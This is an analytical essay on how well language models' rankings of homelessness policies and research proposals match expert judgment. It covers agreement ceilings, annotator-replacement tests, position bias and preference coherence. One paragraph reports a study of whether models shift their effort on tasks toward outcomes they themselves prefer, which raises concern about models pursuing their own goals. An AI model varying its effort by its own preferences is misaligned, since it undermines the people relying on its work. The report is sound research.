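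Statisticians have a more general version of this limit for ordinary correlations. Suppose that each expert gives every policy a score, and that the score is the sum of a shared part, which all experts have in common, and a personal part, which is unrelated from one expert to the next. If the shared part has variance *s*² and the personal part has variance *p*², then the correlation between two experts is

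r = s² / (s² + p²)

A model that expresses only the shared part has a correlation with each expert of

s / √(s² + p²) = √r

The square root of a number between 0 and 1 is larger than the number itself, so a model like this will always correlate with each expert more than the experts correlate with each other. No model can do better unless it also picks up some of the experts' personal parts. If two experts correlate at 0.17, a model without access to those parts can reach a correlation of at most √0.17, or about 0.41, with each expert.

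The table applies the formula to the three cities, using tau in place of a correlation between scores, so the ceilings are only illustrative.

| City | Tau between the two experts | Square root | GPT-4.1's average tau with the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Johannesburg | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| South Bend | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.22 |

Johannesburg is the most informative row. Its experts ordered 45 of 60 pairs the same way, far more than chance would produce, so they clearly have a shared view for a model to match. GPT-4.1 ordered only about 38 pairs as they did, further below the ceiling than in any other city, even though Johannesburg was its best city on first choices alone.

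These samples are small, though. With ten scenarios, an expert tau of 0.17 has a standard error of roughly 0.15, so the South Bend ceiling could be between 0 and about 0.7. The gap between 0.50 and 0.28 in Johannesburg could also be due to chance.

### Can a model replace one of the experts?

Researchers who pay people to label data face a practical version of this question. They want to know whether they can use a model instead of hiring another person, or "annotator". Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, argue that the usual measures of agreement can't settle it. Nobody knows whether a score of 0.6, say, is good enough, since human annotators wouldn't get a perfect score either. Their test compares the model with each person in turn:

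1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 examples, and so does the model.
2. The researcher sets one person aside. For each example, she works out how well the model's label fits the remaining people's labels, and how well the absent person's label fits them. If the task is to choose an option, the fit is the share of the remaining people who chose the same one.
3. She calculates how often the model fits at least as well as the absent person, and how often the person fits at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
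4. She tests whether the model's figure is significantly higher than the person's figure minus a small allowance. The allowance reflects the fact that models are cheaper than people.
5. She repeats this for every person, with a correction for running several tests at once.
6. If the model wins against at least half of the people, she can justify using it in place of a human annotator.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, whose annotators ranged from crowd workers to experts. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method.

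In the invented example, if a researcher sets expert 1 aside, only expert 2 is left to compare with. The model fits expert 2 better than expert 1 does in scenarios 6, 7 and 8, and ties in all the others. The same happens if she sets expert 2 aside. So a model that gives only the standard answer never does worse than the expert who was set aside. That is reasonable if the purpose is to find labels close to the group's, but a pass isn't evidence that the model has any particular expert's insight.

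Even this model's result wouldn't be impressive with only ten scenarios. For fewer than 30 examples, Calderon and colleagues recommend a test that doesn't assume the differences follow a bell curve. Without the allowance for cost, a model would get three wins and no losses by luck one time in eight.

The method also requires the same people to label every example, but in many datasets they don't. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) removes this requirement. It needs at least three human labels for each example, but different people can label different examples.

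A computer draws a random sample of the items, in which an item can appear more than once, and takes three or more human labels for each. These labels form the human panel. The computer then copies the panel and replaces one human label per item in the copy with the model's. For both panels, it calculates Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees. It repeats this many times. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the repetitions, the mixed panel's alpha is higher than the human panel's or lower by less than a set margin.

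The margin is proportional to how much the people disagree. For a panel of the standard size, the default margin is a tenth of their disagreement, so if their alpha is 0.6, the test allows swapping in the model to lower it by up to 0.04. Omar and colleagues ran the test on 18 models and 20 datasets. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with the default prompt and in 95 with each model's best prompt. In many of those cases, adding the model raised the panel's agreement, as one would expect if its answers mainly reflected what the annotators share.

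Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because a pass is meaningful only if the people share a view that the model could preserve. If they agree no more than chance would predict, their alpha is 0, and replacing one of them with a random number generator would leave it at 0. A difference of zero is well within the margin, so the random number generator would pass with enough items.

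South Bend is in this position. A rough correction for chance subtracts 25% from the experts' top-choice agreement and divides by the 75% that remains:

(0.20 − 0.25) / 0.75 = −0.07

The same calculation gives 0.33 for Barcelona and Johannesburg. We could learn something about GPT-4.1 from a pass in those cities, but very little from a pass in South Bend.

Neither test can use the current local rankings, because each city has only two experts. The universal scenarios come closer to meeting the requirements of the test by Calderon and colleagues, since experts from all three cities ranked them, but there are only ten. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items are often enough for the newer test. A third expert in each city would make that test possible if all three experts ranked all forty of their city's scenarios. Across the three cities, that would give 120 scenarios and 360 rankings,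 compared with the current 60 local rankings.

Even then, the pooled result would describe experts in general. Omar and colleagues point out that a model can pass the test while disagreeing with a smaller group of annotators, and they suggest testing each group separately when that matters. Testing a single city separately would leave forty scenarios, so a study of local judgment would need more.

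### A benchmark built around expert agreement

Researchers can design a study so that experts agree enough to provide a useful yardstick. In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton published *TASTE*, which measures how well models judge proposals for AI safety research, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. As with homelessness policy, there is no answer key. A model sees two proposals and predicts which one an experienced researcher preferred, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

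Ten researchers scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were. Four of them assessed each proposal, first alone and then in pairs, discussing their disagreements and revising their scores. Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same research question matched those of colleagues outside their pair just 53% of the time. Discussion alone didn't increase agreement, which was 49% afterwards. But among preferences that researchers were strongly confident about after the discussion, agreement was 68%.

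For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. They treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. After they limited how often any proposal could appear, 92 pairs remained. To estimate how well another expert would do, they compared the answers with scores from researchers who hadn't taken part in the same discussion. Those scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time.

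The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. The others scored between 41% and 59%, all within the range that guessing could produce. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released about six weeks after Fable 5, scored 51%.

This result is very different from the one in South Bend, where GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts more than they agreed with each other, partly because the studies held models to different standards. If Baig and colleagues had kept all the original preferences, a model would have needed only 54% to "outperform" the experts. They raised the standard by selecting questions on which at least one expert saw a clear difference. Le Coz and colleagues didn't ask for confidence or scores, so we can't tell whether the South Bend experts' 20% includes any clear-cut scenarios.

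The 77% isn't a ceiling, either. If two researchers each give the shared answer 87% of the time, independently, they will agree with each other about 77% of the time:

0.87 × 0.87 + 0.13 × 0.13 ≈ 0.77

A model that always gave the shared answer would then score 87%. The true limit may be higher, since the researchers who supplied the answers were strongly confident in them, while those who checked the answers didn't have to be. A model that reached 77% would be as good as another expert and could still improve.

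One cause of the models' low scores was that they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the research question that had prompted it. The models saw the same instructions as the human researchers, which said not to focus on this. With the question in view, Fable 5 was right 31% of the time when both proposals answered the same question, compared with 69% when they answered different ones. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by an average of 17 percentage points on the same-question pairs, although there were only 18 of these. A score well below 50% suggests that a model is applying a standard the experts reject, since ignorance alone would leave it near chance.

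Baig and colleagues also recorded the researchers' discussions and used a language model to sort the disagreements by cause:

| Cause | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
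| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

The personal part of an expert's view evidently includes both mistakes and knowledge that only that expert has. Misreadings and confusing text account for 23% of these disagreements, and leaving them out doesn't make a model's advice worse. But a model that leaves out what only one expert knows may sound more like the average expert while giving worse advice. The proportions may well differ for homelessness policy, but nobody recorded the South Bend experts explaining their choices to each other.

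TASTE partly measures agreement with one researcher, who supplied about 40% of the correct answers. Four proposals also appear ten times each. Without them, the estimate for human experts falls to about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%, which halves the gap between the experts and the model. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance to think. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web.

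A benchmark that scores agreement with experts can't show that a model is better than they are, because it counts every departure from their view as a mistake. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) scored models on results instead. In eight open-ended AI research tasks, the model designed experiments, a separate program ran them, and the model drew conclusions and designed the next ones. Twenty-four human experts did the same, and the best performer on each task set the standard. Claude Opus 5.5, which wasn't among the models in TASTE, exceeded that standard and reached the experts' level with less than half the computing time for experiments.

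This doesn't contradict the TASTE result, because designing experiments is a different skill from judging proposals. It shows that when an outcome can be measured, researchers can try several options and keep the one that works best. A city can't try four housing policies on the same people, so homelessness researchers depend much more on expert judgment.

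## Whether a model has a stable preference to compare

Two experts may disagree because they know or want different things, but a model's choice can change without any such difference. It may choose the container homes for Barcelona on one run and the flats on the next, or switch when someone moves the flats to the top of the list. If this happens often, its agreement with an expert may hold only for one run of one prompt, and the model may have no stable preference to compare.

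Surveys that compare models' values with those of different cultures assume that a model's alignment with a culture is a property of the model, not an artefact of the test. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined this assumption and two others in *Randomness, Not Representation*, and concluded that the survey method has significant limitations and needs systematic robustness checks.

### Four tests of a preference

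A policy preference that is stable enough to compare with an expert's should survive four changes:

1. Running the same prompt again. Models usually pick their words partly at random, and a setting known as temperature controls how much. A researcher can repeat the prompt ten times, say, and count how often the answer changes.
2. Putting the options in another order. With two options, she swaps them. With four, she can rotate them so that each appears once in every position.
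3. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning, for example by labelling the options with letters instead of numbers.
4. Asking for a ranking instead of a choice. The policy at the top of the ranking should be the one the model picks when it can pick only one.

Random variation between runs usually pulls agreement towards chance. Suppose that in each of ten scenarios, a model picks the expert's favourite policy on six runs out of ten. Another model picks her favourite on every run in six scenarios and never in the other four. A single run through the scenarios gives about 60% agreement for both models. Repeated runs would show that the first model's most common answer matches hers in all ten scenarios, compared with six for the second model.

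Position bias, a tendency to pick the option in a certain place on the list, can raise agreement as well as lower it. If the scenario writer tends to put the most conventional policy first, a model that favours the first option will appear to share the experts' conventional views. A model that is sensitive to wording could give another team a different result with an equally sensible prompt. And if a model's choices don't match its rankings, top-choice agreement and tau describe two different sets of preferences.

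Le Coz and colleagues don't report repeating runs or shuffling options for the homelessness benchmark. They also don't report how often a model's recommended policy was the one it ranked first.

### Ranking households in St. Louis

In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) asked language models which homeless households should get scarce support first. These decisions are about people rather than policies, but they involve similar trade-offs. The researchers ran everything more than once.

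The first task used ten pairs of household profiles that an earlier team had shown to 458 online workers. One household in each pair would get transitional housing, which is long-term and intensive, and the other would get emergency shelter. Eight models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B, judged each pair ten times under each of four conditions. In the first three, they received the households' details, forecasts of each household's risk of becoming homeless again, or both. In the fourth, they received the details and made their own forecasts before choosing.

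When the models saw only the forecasts, each followed a consistent rule. Seven favoured the household at lower risk, and GPT-3.5 nearly always favoured the one at higher risk. When they saw only the details, they followed no consistent rule across pairs. The online workers had behaved in much the same way, and Pokharel and colleagues conclude that the models resemble lay people. That conclusion rests on similar patterns of choice, not on how often a model and a person chose the same household. The resemblance is also incomplete, because making a forecast first changed the rule that about a third of the people followed but made little difference to the models.

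These models mostly gave the same answer on repeated runs of the same pair. The results were very different in the second task, which used real intake records from 2021 to 2024. The records were confidential, so the researchers could use only models that ran on their own computers. They chose two small ones, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B.

A ranking of several hundred households is too much to ask for in one prompt, so they built each ranking from pairs:

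1. The model read two households' answers to a questionnaire and chose one for transitional housing. It did this for about 40% of all possible pairs, which the researchers drew at random.
2. A method known as rank centrality turned the choices into a ranking. Imagine a token that moves from household to household, each time jumping at random to one that beat the household it is on. Over many jumps, it spends the most time on households that beat many others, especially others that seldom lose. The ranking follows the share of time the token spends on each.
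3. The researchers repeated the whole procedure to get a second ranking from the same model.

They compared rankings with Spearman's rho, which runs from 1 to −1 like Kendall's tau but depends on how far apart each household's positions in the two rankings are. The table also shows how each ranking correlates with the VI-SPDAT, a vulnerability score that over a thousand North American communities have used to decide who gets help first.

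| Group | Households | Llama: run 1 with run 2 | Llama: each run with VI-SPDAT | DeepSeek: run 1 with run 2 | DeepSeek: each run with VI-SPDAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 325 | 0.25 | −0.18, −0.19 | 0.48 | 0.12, 0.07 |
| Families | 698 | 0.13 | −0.07, −0.20 | 0.28 | 0.22, 0.17 |
| Young people | 561 | 0.20 | −0.15, −0.16 | 0.03 | 0.06, 0.04 |

Correlations with a second official score, which measures medical frailty, ranged from −0.03 to 0.16.

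Each household was compared with about 130 others or more, so a model that judged consistently would have produced two nearly identical rankings, even with a fresh draw of pairs. The correlations are so low that most choices must have been close to random. Even DeepSeek's 0.48 is roughly what we would expect if nearly every single adult had between a 42% and a 58% chance of being chosen in any given comparison. A habit of picking whichever household came first could have the same effect if the order varied between runs, and the paper doesn't separate the two explanations.

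The square-root rule for experts also applies to a model's runs. If two runs correlate at *r*, a single run can't be expected to correlate with anything else at more than √*r*. DeepSeek's rankings of young people correlate at 0.03 between runs, which puts the limit at about 0.17, so their near-zero correlation with the official score is almost no evidence of the model's priorities.

Dividing a model's average correlation with the official score by √*r* estimates the correlation we would get by averaging many runs. For Llama, this estimate is −0.37 for single adults, −0.38 for families and −0.36 for young people. The estimates are rough, but they are similar enough to suggest that Llama had a stable preference despite the noise in its results, and that this preference was negatively correlated with the official score.

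That isn't necessarily a failure of judgment. Llama had to choose which household to prioritise for transitional housing, not which was most vulnerable, and the prompt mentioned forecasts of who would need services again. Llama may have favoured households that seemed likely to do well, as most models in the first task did. Critics also consider the VI-SPDAT biased against some groups and too simple for complex needs.

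Pokharel and colleagues then compared the rankings with caseworkers' actual allocations using the AUC, which here is the probability that a ranking places a randomly chosen household that received intensive support above one that didn't. Chance is 0.5. For single adults, the AUC was 0.69 for the VI-SPDAT, 0.62 for Llama on both runs, and 0.52 and 0.51 for DeepSeek. For families and young people, every ranking, including those from the official scores, had an AUC between 0.51 and 0.57. No ranking could have predicted the allocations very well, because the allocations also depended on which homes were free and on caseworkers' discretion.

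The answers that best explained each ranking also changed from run to run. Living in a car moved single adults in opposite directions in Llama's first and second rankings. For families and young people, questions the household left unanswered were often among the strongest influences.

These results are a good reason not to let a small model rank homeless people. They are much weaker evidence about GPT-4.1, since the larger models in the first task were consistent from run to run, although that task had only ten pairs and much shorter profiles.

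### Changing the order and the wording

Even a model that always repeats its answer may have no stable preference. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* tested this with pairs of policy proposals that 1,991 Chilean, 843 French and 434 Brazilian adults had already chosen between. Three open-weight models received each person's age, sex and position on a left–right scale, then chose between the same pairs. The temperature was zero, which removes nearly all randomness.

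Swapping the two proposals changed between 12% and 31% of the models' choices, depending on the model, the country and the prompt. When a choice changes in this way, the model has picked the same position twice, and so each proposal once. Over the two orders, it matches the person exactly half the time. If a share *f* of choices change and the model matches people at a rate *a* on the rest, then

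average agreement = (1 − f) × a + f / 2

A model that changes its choice on 31% of pairs when the options are reordered would agree with people only about 84% of the time, even if it matched them on every other pair. But position bias explains little of the low agreement in Chile. If a model changed 30% of its choices this way and matched people 57% of the time overall, it would match them only 60% of the time on the pairs where its choice stayed the same.

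The researchers also tested a small wording change on one model, Qwen3-32B. The original prompt gave a person's political position only as a number. Labeling the ends of the scale "extreme left" and "extreme right" changed 28.1% of the Chilean choices, 22.4% of the Brazilian and 20.5% of the French. Agreement with the real people rose by only three to four percentage points.

The labels added information about what the number meant, and a sensible respondent would change some answers on learning which end of the scale was which. In Chile, the correlation between how the proposals divided the model's left-wing and right-wing characters and how they divided real people was about −0.44 in the original order without the labels, and 0.41 with them. But the labels also increased position bias, which is harder to excuse. Swapping the proposals changed 38% of Qwen's French choices and 43% of its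 Brazilian ones, up from 24% and 26% without the labels.

The models were imitating particular people, so these figures don't directly measure how stable their own policy preferences are. A model's own recommendations may be more stable than its answers about what a 40-year-old Brazilian woman on the centre-right would choose. The figures do show that setting the temperature to zero doesn't reduce position bias, even though it makes a model look perfectly consistent.

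### Agreement among the six homelessness models

Agreement among the six homelessness models is an indirect check on how consistent each one is. If runs are independent, two models can't agree with each other more often, on average, than the more consistent of the two agrees with itself. The five models other than Granite shared 70% to 80% of their top choices, so at least four of them must repeat their own choices about 70% of the time or more, which is far above chance.

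This reasoning covers only the order in which the options appeared. If several models tend to choose the first option, that counts as agreement too. Models can also agree and still be wrong about a city. Their choices were more alike in Barcelona and South Bend than in Johannesburg, possibly because they had learned from more of the same material about Spain and the United States, or because the Johannesburg dilemmas were harder.

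The models also gave similar justifications for their top choices. Le Coz and colleagues measured this with Sentence-BERT, which converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They see the high similarity scores as a sign that the models reason in similar ways.

Models can easily give similar reasons for different rankings, because a short justification usually lists benefits without saying how much each one matters. One model might recommend the Barcelona container homes because they offer ill rough sleepers safety, stability and support. Another might recommend the flats because they offer safety, stability and support in an ordinary neighbourhood. Sentence-BERT would rate the two texts as similar, but the models would have made opposite decisions about whether speed matters more than permanence. A justification for the top choice may also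 leave out the other three options, whose order affects tau.

The answer format adds to the problem. The basic prompt told models to give the number of their chosen policy before the justification, so a model that followed it wrote its reasons after making its choice. Only the two GPT models were told to work through the pros and cons first. A researcher could test whether the reasons are related to the choices by comparing how similar two models' justifications are when they chose the same policy and when they chose different ones. If the similarity were about the same in both cases, the justifications would be evidence of little more than a shared vocabulary.

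### The case for coherent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utility Engineering* that models have stable preferences. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or the United States adopting a carbon tax. They presented each pair in both orders and repeated the questions. They then looked for a single scale of value, or utility function, that could account for all of a model's choices.

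In their version, each outcome has an average value μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ converts the gap between the values into a probability. If the averages are 1.0 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 73% of the time.

The scales for more capable models better predicted choices that the researchers had held back. Larger models also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in under 1%. The scales for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini barely changed when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question or relabelled the options. The models had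 similar political values on 150 US policy proposals, which fits the agreement among the six models asked about homelessness.

Even the best models still showed position bias. Mazeika and colleagues argue that models express indifference this way when the prompt doesn't allow a tie. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked option A regardless of which was listed first. It always picked the money when the sum was $10,000, and always picked the car when the sum was $1,000. Treating "always A" as a tie also made the scales fit better across many models.

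### Tests on newer models

Three studies from the summer of 2026 repeat parts of this work on newer models, though not on the strongest ones now available. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) supports the claim that models' preferences are coherent. Zhou and Ackerman fitted preference scales for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, and used them to predict 92% of held-out choices between policy proposals correctly.

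They also found a limit to how much these preferences affect the models' work. They told the models that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. Judges preferred the work that a model did for an outcome it ranked highly only 51% of the time, compared with 77% for work that followed a direct request to try hard. This matters for anyone worried about models pursuing their own goals, but less for policy advice, where the user is asking for the model's choice itself.

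In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object that a scale can fit a fixed list of outcomes without reflecting values that extend to new ones. They took 100 outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. A set about eviction, for example, might range from a day's notice to guaranteed rehousing. They compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. If a model prefers a week's notice to some other outcome, it should also prefer guaranteed rehousing to that outcome.

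When the models compared two versions directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time on average. When they compared the versions with unrelated outcomes, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences never went backwards. GPT-5.4 scored 41% without step-by-step reasoning and 59% with it, and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored higher in both modes. So within that family, coherence improved with reasoning but not with size. The models did best on questions about saving lives and worst on questions about religion and personal freedom, where people disagree most. Many policy dilemmas are probably closer to the second group.

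The test is strict, since one small dip fails a sequence that otherwise rises. It can also be too generous, because any sequence that never falls will pass, even if the model's choices hardly respond to the improvements. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80%, but its choices showed a clear upward trend in only 58% of sequences, the lowest of any model. A flat response is sometimes reasonable, because the unrelated outcome is so good or bad that no version of the policy would change the answer. But a model that tracks an expert has to respond when a policy improves, and a high score on this test doesn't show that it would.

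Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between tasks and then start on the one they had chosen. Preference cycles became rarer as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67 for a set of questions to answer. Some of the weaker models had strong position biases, which create cycles. Without the most biased models, the correlation was −0.60 for the questions and only −0.25 for a set of professional tasks, and the second figure could easily be chance. Some of the apparent growth in coherence may therefore be a decline in position bias.

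Wang and colleagues prefer to include the biased models because they consider choices that depend on position incoherent, whatever the cause. Mazeika and colleagues would call many of the same choices ties. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) provides some independent support for their view, since it found position bias concentrated where a model valued two options almost equally.

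Who is right makes little difference to comparisons with experts. A study that shows each dilemma in only one order will record a tie as a firm preference, and ties are likely to be common in a benchmark of dilemmas because the options are meant to be hard to choose between. Testing every order would also be cheap. Four options have 24 possible orders, so the forty scenarios that the homelessness experts ranked would take 960 prompts per model. Wang and colleagues spent about $800 on all their experiments with 20 models.

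## How experts use local context

A model that gives the same ranking every time can still disagree with a local expert. The usual explanation is that the expert has local context the model lacks. "Local context" covers several things, some of which a model could learn much more easily than others.

### Four kinds of local context

The Barcelona scenario has an example of each:

- Facts about the place. One option is to buy flats in Santa Coloma and Sant Adrià, which the scenario describes as "low-vacancy" towns, meaning that few homes there stand empty. Someone who knows the market could say how many flats come up for sale in a year, and so how long the purchases would take.
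- Limits on what anyone can carry out. Both towns have their own councils, so Barcelona's City Hall can't settle everything itself. Even finding out which rules apply takes local help. *An Agent-Based Model for Poverty and Discrimination Policy-Making* (2023) describes a simulation of Barcelona for which local non-profits helped to identify the relevant local, regional and national laws.
- What a measure means to the people there. To some neighbours at Glòries, another container block means gentrification and the end of their community gardens. The same containers on a disused car park in another city might just look like help.
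- Local values. Suppose everyone agrees about what the gardens mean to the neighbours. They still have to decide whether to keep them and build 50 permanent flats, or to give them up for 92 temporary homes. People in two cities could agree on every fact and answer differently.

A researcher could put most of the facts and legal limits into a two-page briefing. Meanings are harder to convey, because an outsider who reads that neighbours are worried still won't know how worried they are or what would reassure them. Values aren't information about the options. Given what the people of Barcelona value, a model could predict how they would rank the options, but someone would still have to decide whether the model should rank them the same way.

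Le Coz and colleagues write that their experts tailored their decisions to local realities that can worsen the exclusion of homeless people, such as ethnicity in South Africa and religious minorities in South Bend. This sounds like knowledge of what policies mean to particular groups. But the method they describe collected the experts' rankings, not their reasons, so it's hard to tell how much of their disagreement with GPT-4.1 came from such knowledge.

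### Hayek and Lipsky

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the best-known case for local knowledge in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, a 1945 essay against central economic planning. Hayek accepted that a planner could gather scientific knowledge by appointing a committee of suitable experts, but argued that an economy also depends on "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". Hayek's examples include a shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty steamers and an estate agent who knows about temporary opportunities. A planner can't get this knowledge from statistics, because statisticians have to ignore small differences between things to count them together, and those differences may be important.

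Unlike Hayek's planner, who has to work from statistics, a language model can read a paragraph about one landlord in Santa Coloma. But someone has to write that paragraph, and much of this local knowledge goes out of date before anyone writes it down.

Hayek's distinction also complicates the idea of a local expert. A committee could gather the kind of knowledge that a scholar of homelessness has, but not the kind held by the person who answers the phone at a shelter. The experts in the homelessness study work closely with local non-profits, so they probably have some of both.

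*Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the political scientist Michael Lipsky, studies teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public directly. Their cases vary too much for any rulebook to cover, so their employers have to leave them a good deal of discretion. Lipsky argued that the decisions they make and the routines they develop effectively become the policy, whatever the legislature intended.

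Lipsky didn't think front-line workers always used this discretion wisely. They have too many clients and too little time, so they take shortcuts and sometimes favour the clients most likely to count as successes. Pokharel and colleagues conclude that models are poorly aligned with the tacit expertise of street-level bureaucrats, but some of what the models failed to match may have been these shortcuts rather than expertise.

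### The argument from disagreement

Le Coz and colleagues' main statistical evidence that experts use local context comes, oddly, from the scenarios that have none. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Three experts, one from each city, ranked the same ten universal scenarios.
2. They barely agreed, with an average tau of 0.07.
3. If they had relied only on general knowledge of homelessness, they would have agreed more.
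4. The relevant difference between them is the city that each one knows.
5. Therefore each of them was drawing on local context.

The paper infers the importance of local context directly from the low agreement. This conclusion depends on the third and fourth steps, which are both assumptions open to challenge.

The experts may disagree because of their policy philosophies rather than their cities. Some people who work on homelessness think a permanent home has to come first, others think treatment or work does, and a single city can have both. With one expert per city, there is no way to separate the effect of the city from the effect of the person. The two experts in South Bend disagreed on most of their local scenarios, which differences between cities can't explain.

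The city may still matter, because experts from the same city agreed more on their local scenarios, with an average tau of 0.30. But this comparison changes two things at once, since the experts share a city and the scenarios describe it. The gap is also only about 1.8 standard errors, because there are so few scenarios.

It would be better to compare two experts from the same city on the universal scenarios. If they agreed much more than experts from different cities do, philosophy alone would be a poor explanation for the difference. The researchers may already have the data, because the revised paper's description of its method suggests that all six experts ranked the universal scenarios, though it reports results for only three experts.

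Noise is another possible explanation. An expert who ranked the same scenario again a month later might swap the middle two options, and nobody asked the experts to repeat their rankings. Noise is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the two Johannesburg experts agreed with each other far more often than careless rankers would. But the universal scenarios could be harder to rank consistently, because they give experts less information. The figure of 0.07 is also imprecise, and the true level of agreement could plausibly be between about −0.1 and 0.25.

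The explanation closest to the paper's own is that each expert filled in the scenario's missing details from their own city. Two experts might follow the same rule, which is to give out rent vouchers where there are plenty of empty flats and build where there aren't. A universal scenario doesn't specify whether there are empty flats, so an expert who pictures a city with plenty chooses vouchers, and one who pictures a city without them chooses to build. Both have used local context, but they don't disagree, because they would have given the same answer if they had ranked the options for the same city.

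The instructions may have encouraged this, because they asked the experts to use their local knowledge even though ten of the scenarios had no location. If this happened, the low tau shows that the experts were answering different questions. It isn't evidence that they would disagree about a real city, or that knowing a city made their answers better.

Le Coz and colleagues are more cautious elsewhere in the revised paper. They warn against reading too much into GPT-4.1's greater agreement with the South Bend expert than with the other two. They write that experts' opinions may differ because of their policy philosophies or because of how the universal scenarios are "contextualized". Those reasons apply equally to the experts' disagreement with one another.

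### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could test these explanations by having experts rank policies for one another's cities. Each expert would first rank scenarios from their own city and from a city they don't know. They would then read a short briefing on the unfamiliar city, written by people who live there, and rank its scenarios again. After a few weeks, they would rank some scenarios from their own city again with no new information. They would also rank the universal scenarios twice, once as written and once with missing facts added, such as rents and the number of empty flats.

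| Source of disagreement | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of facts and limits | Outsiders' rankings move towards those of the local experts after the briefing |
| Policy philosophy | Each expert favours similar policies in every city, and the briefing changes little |
| Noise | Experts disagree with their own earlier rankings almost as much as with one another |
| Filling in the blanks | Agreement on the universal scenarios rises when the text supplies the missing facts |

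The briefing should contain only facts, because recommendations might make outsiders move towards the local view out of deference. Some experts should get an equally long briefing with nothing relevant in it, to show how much rankings change just because someone asks twice. Each city should have several experts, since the effect of a briefing would otherwise depend on which two people took part.

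The results would probably be hard to interpret. If outsiders moved only halfway towards the local experts' rankings, the remaining gap could be due to different values or to knowledge missing from the briefing. Asking the local experts which facts decided their rankings would help distinguish the two.

### Patient histories and X-rays

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) report a broadly similar experiment, with patients instead of cities. They asked 227 professional radiologists to diagnose past patients from chest X-rays. The radiologists saw either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, predictions from an AI program trained only on X-rays, or both. The clinical history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

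In one part of the experiment, 33 radiologists each assessed the same 60 patients under all four conditions. They waited at least two weeks before assessing a patient again, so that they would forget their earlier answers. A study of local experts could use the same design.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) explain in an earlier version of the paper why the patient's history should help. A cloudy patch on an X-ray could be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, pus from pneumonia is likely. Without a cough, the same patch could be blood, which makes cancer more likely.

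The researchers had five experienced chest specialists assess every patient and used their average opinion as the standard for scoring the answers. Seeing the patient's history reduced the radiologists' average distance from that standard by 4.0%. This is direct evidence that context improves expert judgment, but the improvement is small. The radiologists gave each diagnosis as a probability from 0 to 1 and were off by about 0.22 on average, so a 4% reduction is roughly 0.01.

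The AI's predictions did not significantly improve the radiologists' performance on average, even though the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of them. The radiologists' answers moved about 18% closer to the predictions, which helped when the AI predicted with high confidence that a patient didn't have a condition and hurt when its prediction was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues infer from their statistical model that the radiologists gave the program too little weight and wrongly treated its prediction as independent of their own opinion, although both came from the same X-ray. If a doctor notices a shadow that the program also flags, that is closer to one piece of evidence than two. A housing expert could likewise treat a language model's answer as independent of her own opinion when the model had learned from the reports she had read.

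The specialists who set the standard had also seen the patient histories, so a radiologist who had the history would tend to agree with them more, even if the history was misleading. Agarwal and colleagues got similar results with several other standards, but none of these was a definitive test of what was wrong with each patient, because no such test exists for most chest conditions.

The experiment also concerns the easiest kind of context to pass on, since a clinical history is a set of written facts about one patient. The program lacked it only because its developers had trained it on images. Privacy rules make histories hard to collect for training, but a current language model could read one if a doctor supplied it. Local knowledge that nobody has written down would be harder to give to a model.

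### Auditing for knowledge an algorithm lacks

Experts can have useful knowledge even if an algorithm is more accurate than they are. They may notice something important that the algorithm has no data on, but lose that advantage by judging everything else inconsistently. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a test that can detect this knowledge, which comparing accuracy would miss.

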